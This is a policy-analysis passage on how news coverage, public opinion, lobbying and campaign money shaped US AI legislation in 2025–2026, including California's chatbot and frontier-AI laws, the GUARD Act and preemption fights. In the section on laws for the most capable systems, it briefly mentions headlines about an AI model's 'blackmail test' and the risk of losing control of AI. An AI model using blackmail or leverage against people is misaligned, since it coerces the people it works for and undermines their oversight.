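Public opinion can also affect coverage. Editors can see which stories people click on, and a frightened public gives them a reason to publish more frightening stories. News outlets also report on polls. After Pew's June 2026 survey, TechRadar reported that the share of American adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned about AI had fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%. In local news, residents often oppose a data center before reporters write about the opposition.

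Worried people may also look for more news about AI. A survey might then find that people who read a lot about AI are more afraid of it, even if reading had no effect on them. Researchers could follow the same people over several months to see whether the reading or the worry came first.

A stronger test would repeat the experiment in which small news outlets published articles on randomly chosen dates, but with stories about AI. Researchers could survey people in the weeks before and after publication, asking how worried they were and which laws they favored. Public opinion could not have influenced the choice of dates, so a consistent difference between the surveys before and after publication would be good evidence that the coverage caused it.

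## From news coverage to law

The effect of news coverage on officials is easier to trace than its effect on voters, because officials often name the story or lawsuit that prompted them to act. But a politician can cite a tragedy to win votes for a bill they already wanted, so the order of events matters as much as what officials said.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known status |
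| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 243 | Requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, with extra protections for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| California's AB 1064 | Would have required companion chatbots to meet safety standards before companies offered them to minors | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Federal GUARD Act | Would ban AI companions for minors and make all chatbots disclose that they aren't human | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 |
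| Moratorium on state AI laws | Would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years | Removed from a budget bill in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholds some broadband money | Signed in December 2025 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Would override some state rules for AI developers | Under revision in November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks | In force since January 2026 |
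| New York's RAISE Act | Requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### California's chatbot law

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Companion chatbots*. By then, Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death had been in the news for three months. Reuters' report on Meta's chatbot rules and the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI came almost seven months after the bill, so neither can have inspired it.

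Earlier news coverage probably influenced California's SB 243. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, quotes articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Associated Press and NPR on lawsuits against Character.AI. In a statement included in the analysis, Padilla said the death of a Florida teenager had made the danger evident. But the teenager's mother, Megan Garcia, also campaigned for the bill. She held a press conference with Padilla and testified at several hearings, according to the Office of Senator Padilla. A legislator who met her might have supported the bill without reading any of the articles.

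On August 27, the day after the Raines sued, Padilla wrote to his colleagues about Adam's death. In the letter, posted by the California State Senate (2025), he argued that SB 243 had to keep covering general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, which many people use as companions. He cited court filings and OpenAI's own statements, but no polls. This is consistent with the news influencing politicians directly, without first changing voters' opinions.

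The bill already had majority support before the Raine case. LegiScan's *CA SB243* shows that Assembly committees approved it by 11 to 1 and 9 to 1 in July. After the lawsuit, another committee approved it by 13 to 1, and the full Assembly by 59 to 1. The case may have helped Padilla keep ChatGPT in the bill, since the law covers general-purpose chatbots that can meet a user's social needs.

It helped the bill's other provisions less. The table compares the April version with the law as described in *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill.

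| Subject | April 2025 version | Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal users | Protocol with referral to crisis services | Same |
| Reminders every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | For everyone | For users the company knows are minors |
| Unpredictable rewards and other ways to encourage heavy use | Reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
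| Sexual material for minors | No rule | Reasonable measures to prevent some of it |
| Lawsuits by injured users | At least $1,000 per violation | Same |

Padilla's August letter still listed a rule against addictive engagement among the bill's provisions, so legislators seem to have dropped the rule in the two weeks after the Raines sued, when the danger of chatbots was most prominent in the news. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support over what they called industry-friendly exemptions, according to ArcaMax. TechNet, the technology trade association, opposed even the weaker bill.

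On October 13, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter AB 1064. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign. The group had sponsored AB 1064, so it had a reason to blame lobbying rather than doubts about the bill. Newsday reported the industry's argument that the bill was so broad it would deprive children of useful products such as AI tutors. Supporters of either bill could cite the same deaths, so the news coverage helps explain why California regulated chatbots in 2025 but not why it chose the weaker bill.

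The state went further on September 10, 2026, when Newsom signed several laws to protect children online, including one that limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A photograph from an event that day shows Adam Raine's mother holding a picture of her son (Education Week, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*).

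### Attorneys general and Congress

The state attorneys general are the clearest example of officials responding to a news story. On August 25, 2025, eleven days after Reuters reported on Meta's chatbot rules and before the Raines sued, 44 of them sent AI companies a letter warning that the companies would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) describes the letter as a response to the revelations about Meta, and 404 Media notes that the letter cited reporting by Reuters and The Wall Street Journal.

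The letter didn't change any law. It belongs to what Walgrave and Van Aelst call the symbolic agenda, where studies have found the strongest media influence. Still, the warning carried more weight than a speech because attorneys general can sue. By October 2026, nine states had sued OpenAI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the risks several companies' chatbots posed to children, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Adam Raine's parents and Garcia testified at a Senate hearing the same month. On October 28, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act with cosponsors from both parties at a press conference attended by parents whose children had died or harmed themselves.

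The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 to 0 in April 2026, again with parents watching. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that Hawley called it the Senate's response to rising cases of chatbots grooming children and driving them to suicide. He told Fox News that the industry had lobbied hard against it at the last minute. Civil liberties and privacy groups opposed it too, because they found its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

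A bill that passes committee unanimously is still far from becoming law. In June, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as filling a gap left by Congress. By August, states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, warns legislators against "moral panic" and argues that many of the bills copy measures that failed for social media, such as age verification and outright bans. This criticism has some basis, since nobody knows how often chatbots cause serious harm. It applies less to a rule like SB 243's suicide protocol, which imposes little burden and takes nothing away from other users. Such a rule would be worth having even if serious harm is rare.

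Technology companies have also tried to influence the wording of the new laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they sought exemptions for some of their main products. News coverage can put a bill on the agenda, but few reporters follow the negotiations that determine its exemptions.

### Preemption

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Forty attorneys general objected that month, and 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders in late June to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter version with its main Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal, saying it could let technology companies keep exploiting children. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

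That vote makes the opposition look larger than it was. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, its supporters gained nothing by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were promoting similar language again by November.

The governors and Blackburn probably mattered most. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so a few defections could defeat the provision. Governors also had a reason to object regardless of polls or news coverage, because the moratorium would have taken power away from their states. Child-safety groups had been making the argument that Blackburn used when she withdrew.

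Polls seem to have played a smaller part. Common Sense Media published its poll on the moratorium as part of an existing campaign, so the poll supported opposition that had already begun. The effect of news coverage is harder to assess. No scandal about preemption drove the debate, but stories about chatbots and children may have made senators wary of blocking state protections.

On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order, which didn't require Senate approval, creating a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with burdensome AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. Supporters and opponents of preemption had both published polls showing majorities for their side. Because so few Americans named AI as a top problem, taking the less popular side probably carried little political risk.

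The order can't repeal state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). (The group is unrelated to the Chicago energy institute with the same initials.) In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy center argued that the FTC had no authority to do this either.

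Federal pressure can weaken state AI laws without a court ruling, though. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, while lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. This is only moderate evidence that the lawsuits led to the change, because Colorado's legislators already had doubts about the act and had postponed it in 2025.

Preemption proposals in Congress became narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave state protections for minors in place. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.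 Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, so a revised version may have a better chance than the original moratorium would.

### Laws on the most capable AI systems

No death or scandal comparable to the chatbot cases prompted California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Both bills predate the May 2025 headlines about Claude's blackmail test. The two states passed these laws partly to address the risk of losing control of AI, though very few Americans mention that fear when pollsters ask an open question.

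*Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) describes how State Senator Scott Wiener got SB 53 passed. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader SB 1047 in 2024, after technology companies said it would damage California's AI industry. Wiener based the narrower SB 53 on a report that Newsom had commissioned from AI experts, worked with the governor's office, and approached the major AI companies directly. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed.

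New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final limit is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade publication. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

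News coverage may have helped by making AI risk a respectable subject for legislators, but experts, companies and two governors seem to have been the main influences on these laws. The laws were consistent with public opinion, since most Americans told pollsters they wanted AI safety rules. Legislators therefore had public support for acting, but they couldn't learn from the polls what to require.

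### Why job loss produced little law

Heavy coverage and widespread worry were not enough to make legislators act on jobs first. Dario Amodei's warning was one of the best-known AI stories of 2025, and most adults were worried about job losses. But the best-known federal response was a modest bill that Hawley and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in November 2025. It would make companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, but it would not prevent the layoffs or compensate for them.

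One obstacle is that officials don't agree on a remedy. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. About half (48%) expected AI to reduce jobs in their community. Most (76%) thought retraining would be beneficial, but 58% rejected a universal basic income. These officials don't write state or federal laws, and the data predate 2025, but their answers suggest a more general problem with retraining, the most popular remedy. It costs taxpayers money and may not help if AI also takes the jobs people retrain for.

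In the same survey, the share of officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% after ChatGPT's release, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Pew's measure of public concern also jumped over roughly the same period. Officials may have followed the public, or both may have reacted to the same products and news.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Identifiable victims | Clear culprit | Cheap remedy | Support in both parties |
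| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companion chatbots | Yes | Yes, though companies dispute their responsibility | Yes, for reminders and crisis protocols | Yes |
| Removing the moratorium | No | No | Yes, because it only meant deleting a provision | Yes |
| Most capable AI systems | No | No | Yes, because companies mainly have to publish and report | Not needed in two states run by Democrats |
| Job loss | Few | Disputed | No | For concern, but less for remedies |

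Identifiable victims seem to speed up a response. The attorneys general took eleven days to respond, and Hawley brought bereaved families to his press conference and committee vote. But California and New York regulated the most capable systems even though there were no identifiable victims. The victims of job loss are harder to identify, especially when the damage comes from slower hiring.

The explanation that best fits the results is that bills were more likely to become law when they asked less of companies. Newsom twice vetoed a demanding bill and signed a milder one on the same subject. He vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243, which had reached him in the same month, after the same news coverage. He also vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, so more could have changed in between.

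Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and politics affects how much a remedy costs. SB 243 became cheaper for companies as legislators removed audits and the rule on addictive engagement. Lobbying may therefore determine a remedy's cost, which may then determine whether it becomes law. What a governor will accept can also change, as California's tougher laws of 2026 show.

Support from both parties matters more in Congress than in states where one party controls the government. Republicans and Democrats could agree on protecting children even while they disagreed about regulating business. This may be why the FRONTIER Act would keep state laws protecting minors while overriding other state rules.

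### Campaign money

AI companies' executives and investors also tried to influence who would write the laws by launching Leading the Future in August 2025. This network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates) began with about $100 million and wanted light regulation under a national policy that would override state laws. It also aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The network's largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

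A rival network, Public First, supported stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side, but the result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

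After that primary, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending before late October had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Another possible reason is that supporting a candidate who is almost certain to win reliably gains an ally in Congress, whatever voters think of AI.

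Leading the Future also lost the competitive November race on which it spent the most. It spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats did well nationally, so the result is weak evidence that AI money or data centers caused Graham's loss. Election results also don't measure all of the money's influence, because a legislator might drop a bill for fear of a $10 million campaign.

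Some voters decided on data centers directly. On one day in November 2026, they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such measures usually appear where residents have already organized against a project, so the results don't show how other communities would vote.
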